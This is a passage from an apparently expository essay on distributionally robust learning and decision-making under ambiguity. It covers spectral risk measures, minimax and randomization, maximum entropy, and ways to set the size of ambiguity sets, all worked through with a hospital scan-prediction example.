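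Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, study how much of a coherent measure is determined by its scores for events alone. The upper probability of an event A is the measure's score for a loss of 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. For a law-invariant measure, this depends only on q(A), so it can be written as φ(q(A)) for a single function φ. They show that among all law-invariant coherent measures with the same concave φ, the spectral one gives every loss the highest score.

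The spectral measure with φ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)² is the expected value of the worse of two random draws. The "Dutch" measure, the expected value of the larger of the loss and its mean, has the same φ. Both give 1.95 on F because F has only two possible losses. If half of all cases lose 0, a quarter lose 2 and a quarter lose 6, the spectral measure gives 3.25 and the Dutch measure gives 3.00. No law-invariant coherent measure with this φ can give a lower score than 3.00 in this example. CVaR has no such gap because it is the only law-invariant coherent measure with its φ. Deciding how much to overweight every event therefore fully determines the criterion in the case of CVaR, but not in general.

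The slope of φ at zero is the largest factor by which the measure can inflate a small probability. For CVaR of the worst quarter, the slope is 4, so the CVaR of a nonnegative loss is at most four times its mean. The square root has an infinite slope at zero. Among a million training examples, it gives the worst one a weight of 0.001, which is a thousand times its share, and this factor keeps rising as the dataset grows. Fröhlich and Williamson find that the most basic difference between measures is how they treat extreme losses, but caution that measures that differ by at most a bounded factor can still behave differently in practice.

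Fröhlich and Williamson trained models with coherent and spectral objectives and found that the solutions were more robust and more risk-averse. They evaluated the models by plotting the CVaR of the losses and by drawing Lorenz curves, which economists use to show how unequally income is spread. The CVaR plot is a good choice because it doesn't favor the objective used in training. If one model's CVaR is no higher than another's at every level, its risk is no higher under any law-invariant coherent measure.

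### Matching probabilities

A hospital that uses the square-root distortion may trust its 10% figure and dislike high losses, or it may doubt the figure. Fröhlich and Williamson call it "hallucinated ambiguity" when someone with a single distribution adds a set of others to the problem because that distribution may be wrong. *Aggregate then evaluate* offers a way to separate taste from doubt using the matching probability v(A), the known chance of winning a prize that the agent finds as good as winning the same prize if A happens. The agent's taste for risk affects both bets equally and cancels out. A hospital that trusts its figure matches a bet on a rare scan with a known chance of 0.1. If its distortion instead reflects doubt, the hospital matches that bet with a known chance of 0.051, and a bet on a common scan with 0.684.

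The agent in this theory turns each act into a single distribution, in which the chance of getting more than x is v(X > x). It then evaluates that distribution with the criterion it uses for known risks, such as the mean, expected utility or a distortion. According to the 2025 theorem, such an agent ranks acts by the worst value of its criterion over some set of distributions if and only if its matching probabilities are supermodular.

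Supermodularity is sufficient because the core then contains a distribution that makes every bad outcome of the act as likely as possible at the same time, and any criterion that assigns higher values to better outcomes is lowest at that distribution. Without supermodularity, an agent can be ambiguity-averse by the definition in *Aggregate then evaluate* and still not be robust. For example, suppose it matches "common or A" with 0.6, "common or B" with 0.6, and "common" alone with 0. Any distribution that gives both pairs at least 0.6 gives common scans at least 0.2, so these values cannot be worst cases over any set of distributions.

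### What comonotonic additivity asks of a learner

Suppose a predictor's total loss is the loss from extra tests plus the loss from wrong treatment, and both are lowest on common scans, higher on A and highest on B. Comonotonic additivity requires the score of the total to equal the sum of the two scores. Fröhlich and Williamson give the usual rationale, that losses which rise and fall together cannot hedge each other. In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) apply spectral measures to vehicles that must avoid obstacles. They cite robotics researchers who consider the defining properties of these measures, including comonotonic additivity, a mark of rational risk assessment.

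The rationale is convincing if the learner trusts its distribution, because the same cases are then bad for both costs, but it is weaker under ambiguity. Suppose the tests cost 2 on either disease and wrong treatment costs 3 on B only. The worst expected cost of the tests is 0.8, at the north clinic, and that of wrong treatment is 0.6, at the south clinic. The total is at most 1.1, because the model will be used at only one clinic. The costs are comonotonic, but they depend on different unknown shares, and a high share of one kind comes with a lower share of the other. A hospital that knows this has good reason to reject additivity, since accepting it would mean preparing for an expected cost of 1.4, which no clinic reaches.

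Additivity has one advantage for a learner who is unsure how loss translates into harm. With a convex capacity, a worst-case distribution depends only on how the losses rank the states, so any increasing transformation of the losses leaves it unchanged. In ordinary DRO over the two clinics, raising the predictor's loss on B from 6 to 9 moves the worst case from the north clinic to the south, but the Choquet learner's worst case remains the population with 20% of each disease.

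## When does robust learning choose what a Bayesian would choose?

A Bayesian settles on one distribution and picks the model with the lowest expected loss under it. The robust hospital, which allows for rare shares from 0.05 to 0.3, chooses G over F. G is also a best choice for a Bayesian who settles on any single share from 0.2 to 0.3. Results from game theory show when a robust choice must also be a best choice for some Bayesian.

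### A game against nature

DRO is equivalent to a game between the learner, who picks a model, and an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks a distribution p from the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$. The learner pays nature the expected loss. The learner may also randomize, using a probability distribution ζ over models, and $\mathcal{R}_p(\zeta)$ is then the expected loss averaged over ζ. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

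$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \min_{\zeta} \mathcal{R}_p(\zeta) \;\le\; \min_{\zeta} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{R}_p(\zeta).$$

On the left the learner responds to a known distribution, as a Bayesian does. The right side is DRO with randomization allowed.

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. The version in Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, a variant of John von Neumann's theorem of 1928, requires finitely many possible data points, a bounded loss, a closed and convex ambiguity set, and a learner who may randomize. If there are also only finitely many models, the game has a saddle point. This is a pair $(p^*, \zeta^*)$ such that, for every p in $\mathcal{P}$ and every ζ,

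$$\mathcal{R}_p(\zeta^*) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{p^*}(\zeta^*) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{p^*}(\zeta).$$

The right-hand inequality shows that ζ* is a best choice for a Bayesian who believes p*, and the left-hand one shows that p* is the worst distribution for ζ*. Any other ζ has a worst-case expected loss of at least $\mathcal{R}_{p^*}(\zeta)$, which is at least the worst-case expected loss of ζ*, so ζ* also solves the DRO problem. The distribution p* is least favorable, meaning that no other distribution in the set has a best response with a higher expected loss.

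With F and G available, the best response has a loss of 1 + 5p when p is below 0.2 and a loss of 2 when p is 0.2 or higher. Every share from 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore least favorable.

### When a coin lowers the worst case

Now suppose the hospital considers shares from 0.1 to 0.6, and G is not available. The only alternative to F is a new predictor, for which we reuse the letter K. It loses 4 on a common scan and 1 on a rare one, so its expected loss is 4 − 3p.

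| Choice | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 3/8 | Loss at p = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.5 | 2.875 | 4 | 4 |
| K | 3.7 | 2.875 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| F with probability 3/8, otherwise K | 2.875 | 2.875 | 2.875 | 2.875 |

A hospital that must install one predictor for every scan chooses K, which guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 3.7. There is no saddle point, because K's worst share is 0.1, where F is the better choice. If the hospital instead uses F with probability 3/8 for each scan and K otherwise, the expected loss is 2.875 on either kind of scan. The least favorable share is 3/8, which is not the worst case for either predictor.

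A Bayesian who believed the share was 3/8 would have no reason to toss the coin, because F, K and every mixture of them tie at that share. Breaking the tie in favor of F would give a worst case of 4. Grünwald and Dawid give a starker example, in which the learner guesses a yes-or-no outcome, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and knows nothing about the odds. Even odds are least favorable, and at those odds every way of guessing is a Bayesian choice, but only guessing by a fair coin toss is robust. Finding the least favorable distribution therefore narrows the search for a robust choice but doesn't always identify one.

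### Why convex problems need no coin

Suppose that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and that any average of two allowed parameter settings is also allowed. If a coin picks θ₁ with probability w and θ₂ otherwise, then on every data point

$$h(w\theta_1 + (1-w)\theta_2,\, \xi) \;\le\; w\,h(\theta_1, \xi) + (1-w)\,h(\theta_2, \xi).$$

The averaged model does at least as well on each data point as choosing between the models by coin flip, so it does at least as well under every distribution. This holds, for example, in linear regression with squared error. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) prove more generally, in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, that randomizing cannot help when both the risk measure and the set of available decisions are convex.

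The inequality can fail when averaging the parameters of neural networks, but averaging their predictions often works instead. If two networks give the correct diagnosis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average loss of 0.65. The averaged prediction, 0.6, has a loss of 0.51. Predictions can't be averaged this way when the output is a single action, such as operating or not operating.

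For problems that are not convex, Delage and colleagues find that whether randomizing can help depends on whether the distribution is known (risk) or unknown (ambiguity). If it is known, randomizing cannot improve the score under CVaR, any other spectral measure or the entropic measure. If it is unknown, then for any ambiguity-averse measure that meets a mild continuity condition, they construct a problem in which randomizing strictly helps. Their example is an urn with balls of many colors in unknown proportions. The player names a color and pays a penalty if the drawn ball has it. A player who settles on one color might be certain to lose, because every ball might be that color, but one who picks among 100 colors at random loses only 1% of the time, whatever the proportions.

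### Does a coin toss remove ambiguity?

Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that choosing a color by coin toss gives even odds on Ellsberg's unknown urn, which removes any reason to prefer the known one. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that Raiffa evaluates the bet for each color of ball, but someone can just as naturally evaluate it for each side of the coin, and then it is still ambiguous. Saito considers both views legitimate and derives a criterion that combines them, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 represents the agent's belief that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty.

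Applied to losses, the criterion scores a hospital that uses F with probability w at

$$\delta \max_{p}\left\{w\,\mathcal{R}_p(F) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{R}_p(K)\right\} + (1-\delta)\left\{4w + 3.7(1-w)\right\}.$$

The first term is the worst case of the mixture, and the second averages the separate worst cases. With w = 3/8, these are 2.875 and 3.81. The coin beats K's 3.7 whenever δ exceeds 0.12, so the hospital needs only a little confidence in the hedge to choose the coin.

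How often the hospital tosses the coin matters too. With a fresh toss for each of ten thousand scans, its average loss will be close to 2.875 whatever the share. With one toss on installation day, it keeps F or K for good, and its average loss again depends on the unknown share. A single toss also creates a commitment problem, which Delage and colleagues discuss for random decisions in general. If the coin selects F, the hospital can still install K, whose worst case is lower. Delage and colleagues suggest handing the decision to a third party or announcing the plan in advance. Some people reject any criterion that favors randomizing because of this inconsistency, and Delage and colleagues don't argue against them.

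In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested whether people treat a random device as a hedge. Subjects could win 10 euros by betting on a bag with one red and one blue chip, or 10.20 euros by betting on a bag whose colors they didn't know. When subjects made a single decision, about half chose the known bag. When they decided once for red and once for blue, and a die determined which decision counted, between 25% and 29% made choices consistent with strict ambiguity aversion. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects thus acted as if the die were a hedge. Rolling the die before or after the draw of the chips made no clear difference. A follow-up found no sign that subjects who made a single decision mentally tossed a coin, as Raiffa had proposed.

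The experiment shows how people treat a hedge, which is weak evidence about how they should treat one. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang address that question more directly in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. They report that subjects did not fully understand the problem, and that explaining it further moved their choices toward what models of ambiguity aversion predict. If subjects were averse to ambiguity only because they had missed Raiffa's point, we would expect the explanation to move their choices away from those predictions.

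### Log loss and maximum entropy

In some problems the least favorable distribution is itself the robust answer. Suppose the learner has to state a distribution q for an outcome x and loses −log q(x). If the outcome has distribution p, the best answer is p, and its expected loss is the entropy of p,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

The least favorable distribution is therefore the one with the highest entropy in the set. Grünwald and Dawid show that, for closed convex sets under very general conditions, the unique robust choice is to state this distribution. Suppose a hospital forecasts whether the next scan is rare. If it considers shares of rare scans from 0.05 to 0.3, it should forecast a probability of 0.3. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.6, it should forecast 0.5.

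The proof is short when the set contains every distribution with a given average. Suppose that scans have a severity of 0, 1 or 2, and the hospital knows only that the average severity is 0.5. The maximum-entropy distribution has the form $p^*(x) = e^{a + bx}$, which here gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Its log loss, −a − bx, is linear in severity, so its expected loss depends only on the average and is 0.90 under every distribution in the set. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.90 under p*, which is in the set, so its worst case is higher.

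The idea goes back at least to Flemming Topsøe's 1979 work, and Grünwald and Dawid extend it to other losses. They define the generalized entropy of p as the lowest expected loss that any choice can achieve under p. For guessing a number under squared error, this is the variance. At a saddle point, the robust choice is a best response to the distribution with the highest generalized entropy. They present this as a mathematical result and endorse neither maximum entropy nor the worst-case rule.

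### Wald's complete class theorem

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every distribution in the set and better under at least one. Wald proved in the 1940s that, under broad conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayesian choice for some prior or a limit of such choices. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case of finitely many distributions and decisions, where limits are unnecessary. The proof again uses a hyperplane. Each rule has a list of expected losses, one for each distribution, and randomization makes the set of these lists convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower boundary of this set. A hyperplane that touches the set there has nonnegative coefficients, which we can rescale into a prior.

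In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach, including his minimax rule, may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would.

The conclusion depends on randomization. Suppose the hospital can't randomize between models, considers shares from 0.1 to 0.6, and can install F, K or a third predictor that loses 3 on every scan. DRO chooses the third, because its worst-case expected loss is 3, compared with 4 for F and 3.7 for K. A Bayesian would never choose it, because at every share either F or K has an expected loss of at most 2.875. So a learner that must pick a single model from a nonconvex class can make a choice that no belief about the share would justify.

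### Is DRO Bayesian in disguise?

Even when a saddle point exists, the belief that would lead a Bayesian to the robust choice is specific to the decision problem. With shares from 0.1 to 0.6, a Bayesian could choose the coin between F and K only at a belief of 3/8, and the robust forecast under log loss only at 0.5. The hospital's information is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the loss and the available options.

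Sometimes no single belief can explain two choices between predictors. With the range from 0.05 to 0.3, the hospital prefers G to F, which a Bayesian would do only if the share were at least 0.2. Suppose the hospital must also choose between H, whose expected loss is 2.6 − 2p, and a predictor that loses 2.4 on every scan. H's worst-case expected loss is 2.5, so the hospital takes the constant predictor. A Bayesian would agree only if the share were at most 0.1. Like Ellsberg's subjects, the hospital acts in each choice as if the share were unfavorable, which means high in the first choice and low in the second.

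Suppose these decisions are for two wards that have the same unknown share and read equal numbers of scans. The hospital's separate choices have a total loss of 4.4 per pair of scans. It could instead install H in the second ward and choose at random for each scan in the first, using F with probability 0.4 and G otherwise. That plan has an expected total loss of 4.2 at every share, and it is a Bayesian choice at a share of 0.2. The hospital therefore chooses as a Bayesian would if it treats the two wards as one problem, but not if it treats them separately.

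The same thing happens in financial markets. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an ambiguity-averse investor who knows the price may refuse to trade over a wide interval of prices, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) find that an observer can't distinguish the two kinds of investor when they use limit orders, which commit them in advance to the prices at which they will trade. "Bayesian in disguise" therefore describes a learner who adopts a complete plan once, with randomization allowed, but not one who applies the worst-case rule afresh to each decision.

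The least favorable distribution also doesn't change with evidence as a belief should. Grünwald and Dawid warn that the known conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating carries over to their general version of maximum entropy. Suppose the hospital that forecasts 0.5 is about to learn whether the share lies between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.3 and 0.6. Its next forecast will be 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A Bayesian's current estimate is the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so a Bayesian that forecast 0.5 now would have to be certain of the second case.

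The least favorable distribution is stable when one distribution is worst for every option. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (Bernard, Junike and colleagues, 2023) describes an investor who is unsure of a stock's average growth rate but knows that it exceeds the interest rate. Under the paper's assumptions about the market, the lowest growth rate is least favorable for every increasing utility function, so the robust investor behaves like an ordinary one who believes that rate. Similarly, if every available predictor does at least as badly on rare scans as on common ones, a hospital that puts the share of rare scans between 0.05 and 0.3 always chooses as if it were 0.3. This no longer holds once H is available. Choosing between F and H, the robust hospital tosses a coin and the least favorable share is 0.23, while a Bayesian who believed in 0.3 would install H.

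## Does the size of an ambiguity set measure evidence or attitude?

The hospital's ranges for the share of rare scans have so far come from nowhere in particular. Suppose the staff now calculate one from data, using the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If the observed share in n scans is $\hat p$, the interval consists of every p with

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

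With z = 1.96, it contains the true share in about 95% of samples.

| Rare scans in the sample | 95% interval for p | F's worst case | G's worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.055 to 0.174 | 1.87 | 2 | F |
| 3 of 30 | 0.035 to 0.256 | 2.28 | 2 | G |

ERM picks F both times because the observed share is 0.1 in both samples. DRO's choice also depends on the amount of data, so in this example the width of the set seems to measure how little the hospital knows.

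But the staff also had to choose the 95% confidence level. They install G once the interval reaches 0.2, which happens at confidence levels above 83% with 30 scans and above 98.8% with 100. Two hospitals with the same 100 scans will install different predictors if one uses 95% and the other 99%. With 1,000 scans, the interval would reach 0.2 only at z = 7.9, far beyond any level in common use, so the hospital's caution affects the decision only while data are fairly scarce.

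### Covering the distribution or bounding the loss

The usual argument for using a confidence region as the ambiguity set is that if the set contains the true distribution, no model's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case expected loss over the set. A set that contains the true distribution 95% of the time therefore gives valid bounds at least 95% of the time.

A guarantee of "at least 95%" can be much more cautious than it needs to be. F's bound fails only when the true share lies above the interval, which happens in about 2.5% of samples, not 5%. The excess caution grows when the data can take many possible values. Lam (2016) found this in a simulated inventory problem in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Lam drew 30 demands from a known distribution, built a divergence ball large enough to contain that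 distribution 95% of the time, and checked whether the true expected loss lay between the lowest and highest expected losses in the ball. Over 1,000 repetitions, it did 99.6% of the time with five possible demand levels, and practically always with ten or more.

The ball was too large because its radius allowed for errors in every probability, when the aim was to bound only one number, the expected loss. Lam then used a smaller radius, suited to estimating a single number, and the coverage of the expected loss fell to about 95%. With ten demand levels and a large sample, this smaller ball contains the true distribution only about 8% of the time, and with continuous data it never does. So a set can give accurate bounds on the expected loss without containing all the distributions that are plausible given the data.

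Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend this approach to a broad class of divergences. They scale each divergence so that its function f has second derivative 2 at 1, which for KL means doubling it, and set the radius to ρ/n. For a two-sided 95% interval, ρ is 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In large samples,

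$$\max_{D_f(p\|q)\,\le\,\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] + \sqrt{\frac{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\ell)}{n}},$$

where q is the empirical distribution. To see why, write p = q(1 + δ), where δ is the relative change in each probability. The expected loss changes by $\mathbb{E}_q[\delta\ell]$, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[\delta^2]\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\ell)}$, and for small changes the divergence is approximately $\mathbb{E}_q[\delta^2]$.

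F's loss has a variance of 2.25, so the formula adds 0.29 to its mean loss with 100 scans and 0.54 with 30. The hospital again chooses F with 100 scans and G with 30. The Wilson interval is a ball of this kind, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/t.

The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the added margin in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the margin. A Wasserstein ball that must cover the true distribution shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for d-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, halving its radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Kuhn and colleagues report that newer methods, which size the ball for the quantity of interest instead, recover the 1/√n rate.

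The interval that Duchi and colleagues construct covers the lowest expected loss that any model in the class could achieve. Bounding the loss of the model the learner chooses is harder, since the choice depends on the same data. Lam handles this by requiring the bound to hold for all models at once, which can require a larger radius for a richer class. Two hospitals with the same data and confidence level may then need different radii because they are considering different models, and it would be odd to call that a difference in what they know about patients.

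### The least cautious prediction

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, arrive at a worst case from a goal that involves no ambiguity set. Suppose a hospital uses n scans to predict each model's expected loss, and is disappointed if the model it installs has a higher expected loss than predicted. It wants the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, whatever the true distribution. Subject to that, it wants its predictions to be as low as possible. For finitely many possible data points, the unique best prediction is

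$$\max_{p:\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,p)\,\le\, r}\mathbb{E}_p[\ell],$$

where $\hat q$ is the empirical distribution.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which n draws from p produce an empirical distribution close to $\hat q$ with probability roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\|p)}$. If the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\|p)$ exceeds r, the sample is so unlikely under p that the hospital can ignore p. If it is below r, the hospital can't predict less than the expected loss under p, because it would be disappointed too often if p were true.

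The empirical distribution is the first argument of this divergence, whereas it was the second in the KL penalty. The order matters when every training scan is common. The KL penalty then gives rare scans no weight, but the reversed divergence is −log(1 − p), where p is the share of rare scans, so with r = 0.05 the set still includes rare shares of up to 0.049.

This justification for DRO depends on an asymmetric attitude to errors, not on ambiguity aversion. The hospital minds a prediction that is too low much more than one that is too high, and r expresses how much more. The theorem concerns the quality of the prediction, and doesn't show that the chosen model will have a lower true loss than the one ERM would have chosen.

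The radius here equals r and does not shrink with more data. At an observed share of 0.1, the hospital chooses F only if r is below 0.037, whether it has a hundred scans or a million. If it holds r fixed, it demands more and more certainty as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the predictions then fail to converge to the true optimum. A hospital that accepts a fixed small chance of disappointment would reduce r roughly in proportion to 1/n.

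### Perception and aversion in the same set

In maxmin expected utility, the set comes from choices, and choices reflect both what an agent considers possible and how much it fears the worst of it. The α-maxmin rule, a descendant of a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, tries to separate the two by giving weight α to the worst case and the rest to the best case:

$$\alpha \max_{p \in C}\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] + (1-\alpha)\min_{p \in C}\mathbb{E}_p[\ell].$$

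Suppose a hospital considers rare shares from 0 to 0.4 and has α = 0.75. It scores F at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, and H, whose expected loss is 2.6 − 2p, at 0.75 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 2.4. A maxmin hospital that considers only shares from 0.1 to 0.3 gives F and H the same scores. The two hospitals also agree about every other predictor, so nobody could tell from their choices which has the wider set and which is more averse to ambiguity.

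The same problem arises with more than two states. For any k > 1, a maxmin set C can be widened to the set of all combinations kp − (k − 1)q with p and q in C. If none of these combinations has a negative probability, the α-maxmin rule over the wider set with α = k/(2k − 1) gives every act the same score as maxmin over C. The hospitals above correspond to k = 1.5.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, address this by defining perceived ambiguity in terms of choices. They keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. An agent unambiguously prefers f to g if it prefers f and still does when both are mixed with any third act in any proportion. They prove that there is a set C of distributions such that f is unambiguously preferred to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every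 distribution in C. They interpret C as the ambiguity that the agent perceives. Each act's score then lies between its worst and best expected utility over C, at a point given by a coefficient between 0 and 1.

For a maxmin agent, C is Gilboa and Schmeidler's set and the coefficient is always 1, so maxmin is the most averse attitude possible toward a given perceived ambiguity. But the method also assigns the range from 0.1 to 0.3, and a coefficient of 1, to the hospital that actually considers shares from 0 to 0.4, because its choices are the same. Here the method separates perceived ambiguity from attitude only by definition, and it misdescribes that hospital's state of mind.

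Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that they count an agent who notices ambiguity but ignores it as perceiving none. They also acknowledge that, because they attribute every violation of independence to ambiguity, an agent with unusual attitudes to known odds appears to perceive more ambiguity than it does. For example, the hospital that trusts its 10% figure but averages the worst quarter of cases would get a set of probabilities running from 0 to 0.4.

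### Starting from the information

If choices can't separate perception from aversion, the alternative is to include the information in the theory from the start. Giraud and Tallon argue in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?* that this is crucial for measuring attitudes to imprecise information. Gajdos and colleagues do this by starting with a set P given by the information, which their agent shrinks to a fraction ε of its width.

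They call agent B more averse to imprecision than agent A if, whenever A would rather bet on an event with precise information than with imprecise information, B would too. They prove that this holds exactly when B's selected set contains A's, regardless of how the two agents feel about known risks. So when the information is held fixed, the size of the selected set measures attitude.

Suppose the hospital treats its Wilson interval as P. With 3 rare scans in 30, F's worst case over the shrunken interval is 1.73 + 0.55ε, so the hospital chooses G only if ε exceeds 0.49. With 10 rare scans in 100, the evidence is strong enough that it chooses F at every ε, so the hospital's attitude affects the choice only in the smaller sample.

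Evidence and attitude are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because Gajdos and colleagues assume that the agent knows P contains the truth. A confidence interval may not contain it, and someone has to choose the confidence level. A high level with a small ε can lead to the same decision as a lower level with ε = 1, so the separation is meaningful only after people have agreed on a level by convention.

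*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* builds the ambiguity set from probabilities over the candidate distributions and a separate attitude parameter, so it doesn't need a confidence level. The set widens with greater ambiguity aversion and shrinks as the probabilities concentrate on one distribution.

### How practitioners choose the radius

Few people who train models measure anyone's ambiguity aversion. They set the radius by one of several methods, each of which requires the user to supply some other number or judgment.

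| Method | What the user supplies | Resulting radius or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A confidence level | The smallest radius that achieves it |
| Target | An acceptable expected loss | The largest radius at which some model still meets the target |
| Detection error | A tolerated error rate for a statistical test | A penalty whose worst case the test would miss that often |
| Cross-validation | Held-out data | The radius with the lowest held-out loss |
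| Mean-variance frontier | A preferred trade-off | The radius that achieves it |

With a target of 1.8, for example, the hospital must choose F and can tolerate rare shares of up to 0.16, whereas with a target of 2 it can choose G and tolerate any rare share.

Hansen and Sargent's work on multiplier preferences uses detection-error probabilities, on the principle that a worst case is worth guarding against only if the available data could not easily distinguish it from the reference distribution. At λ = 5, F's worst case has a rare share of 0.232, compared with 0.1 in the reference distribution. A test that picks whichever share makes the sample more likely errs about 21% of the time with 20 scans, but only 3.5% of the time with 100. Someone who wanted an error rate of at least 10% would accept λ = 5 with 20 scans but require a larger λ, meaning less caution, with 100. The user has to choose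 this minimum error rate, like a confidence level, and can then use it to convert sample size into a radius or penalty.

Cross-validation, by contrast, appears to determine the size of the set from the data. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) report in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that the results depend heavily on the problem. For a classifier of breast tumors trained on 569 cases, resampling selected a KL penalty with λ = 5, which improved the expected log-likelihood by 1.1% over ordinary training. For a portfolio of ten assets with only 50 months of returns, it selected no robustness, although the return distribution was highly uncertain by design. Confidence levels of 90% or more led to very conservative portfolios.

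They argue that the penalty weight should not be tuned to optimize the average. In the portfolio problem, a weight of λ = 1/3 reduced the variance of the results by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. Adding a little robustness to ERM typically has this effect. The ERM solution already minimizes the average training loss, so a small step away from it hardly changes the average, while the variance can fall in proportion to the step. They therefore plot mean against variance for a range of penalties and let the user pick a point.

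*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) later generalized the second axis to worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case expected loss rises as the set begins to grow. For smooth divergences this is the standard deviation of the loss, and for total variation it is the gap between the highest and lowest losses. F's sensitivity is 1.5 by the first measure and 5 by the second. G's is zero by both, but its expected loss is 0.5 higher. The frontier shows how much expected loss a hospital must accept to reduce sensitivity, but a hospital that trusted its distribution completely and disliked variable losses might pick the same point.

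### Doubt that more data does not remove

All the shrinking radii above assume that the training data come from the population in which the model will be used. If a model trained on scans from a general clinic is used at a referral center, a radius proportional to 1/n shrinks to zero as clinic scans accumulate, but the main source of error, the difference between the two populations, remains.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, model such a shift by letting an arbitrary distribution replace a fraction κ of the training distribution. If the clinic's rare share is 0.1, the new share can be as high as 0.1 + 0.9κ. F's worst case is then 1.5 + 4.5κ, and the hospital should choose G if κ is above 1/9. Chen and colleagues point out that κ cannot be determined from training data alone, so they treat it as a "robustness budget" and tune it by validation.

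In one experiment they predicted California house prices, training in the east of the state and testing in the west. They tuned the budget by holding out one block of the eastern region at a time, so each validation round involved a small geographic shift. Their method had an average error of about $107,000 in the west, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ERM. Differences within the east may have been a useful stand-in for the difference between east and west, but the method also used a different reference distribution from its competitors, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tuning alone.

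A radius tuned by validation therefore reflects how much protection helped on particular held-out data, with a particular loss and model class. If the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, the radius is a regularization strength chosen to minimize estimated average loss, and someone with no aversion to ambiguity would choose it the same way. If the held-out data come from other populations, the radius also reflects how much those populations differ from the training data. It then supports a claim about deployment only to the extent that the new population differs from the training data in similar ways.

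The user's attitude can still affect the radius through how they combine the validation results. Suppose the hospital tests its predictors at three other sites, where 10%, 15% and 30% of scans are rare. F's expected losses are 1.5, 1.75 and 2.5, which average 1.92. A hospital that tunes for the average will therefore set a radius small enough that it chooses F, while one that tunes for the worst site will set a radius large enough that it chooses G. Both hospitals have the same evidence and use it to set the radius.

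## What changes when the candidate distributions are given probabilities?

A hospital that takes the worst case over rare shares from 0 to 0.4 assigns F a loss of 3, however likely it thinks 0.4 is. Suppose the staff believe there is a 75% chance that the site using the model sees no rare scans and a 25% chance that it is a referral center with a rare share of 0.4. F's expected loss is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, which averages to 1.5. A Bayesian uses that average and installs F. An ambiguity-averse hospital can accept the same probabilities and still give the bad case extra weight.

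### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a criterion of this kind. Written for losses, it is to minimize

$$\int \varphi\big(\mathcal{R}_p(\theta)\big)\,dQ(p),$$

where Q is the agent's belief about which distribution p is true and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the agent is neutral toward ambiguity and behaves like the Bayesian. If φ is convex, the agent prefers a model whose expected loss varies less from one candidate distribution to another. Klibanoff and colleagues take Q to represent the ambiguity that the agent perceives and φ to represent its attitude, and they present this separation as a key feature of the model.

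With $\varphi(t) = e^{t/\beta}$, an equivalent score in units of loss is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[e^{\mathcal{R}_p(\theta)/\beta}]$. This has the same form as the closed form of the KL penalty, with candidate distributions in place of data points, so it equals

$$\max_{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}[\mathcal{R}_p(\theta)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\right\}.$$

The worst case is now over beliefs P about which distribution is true.

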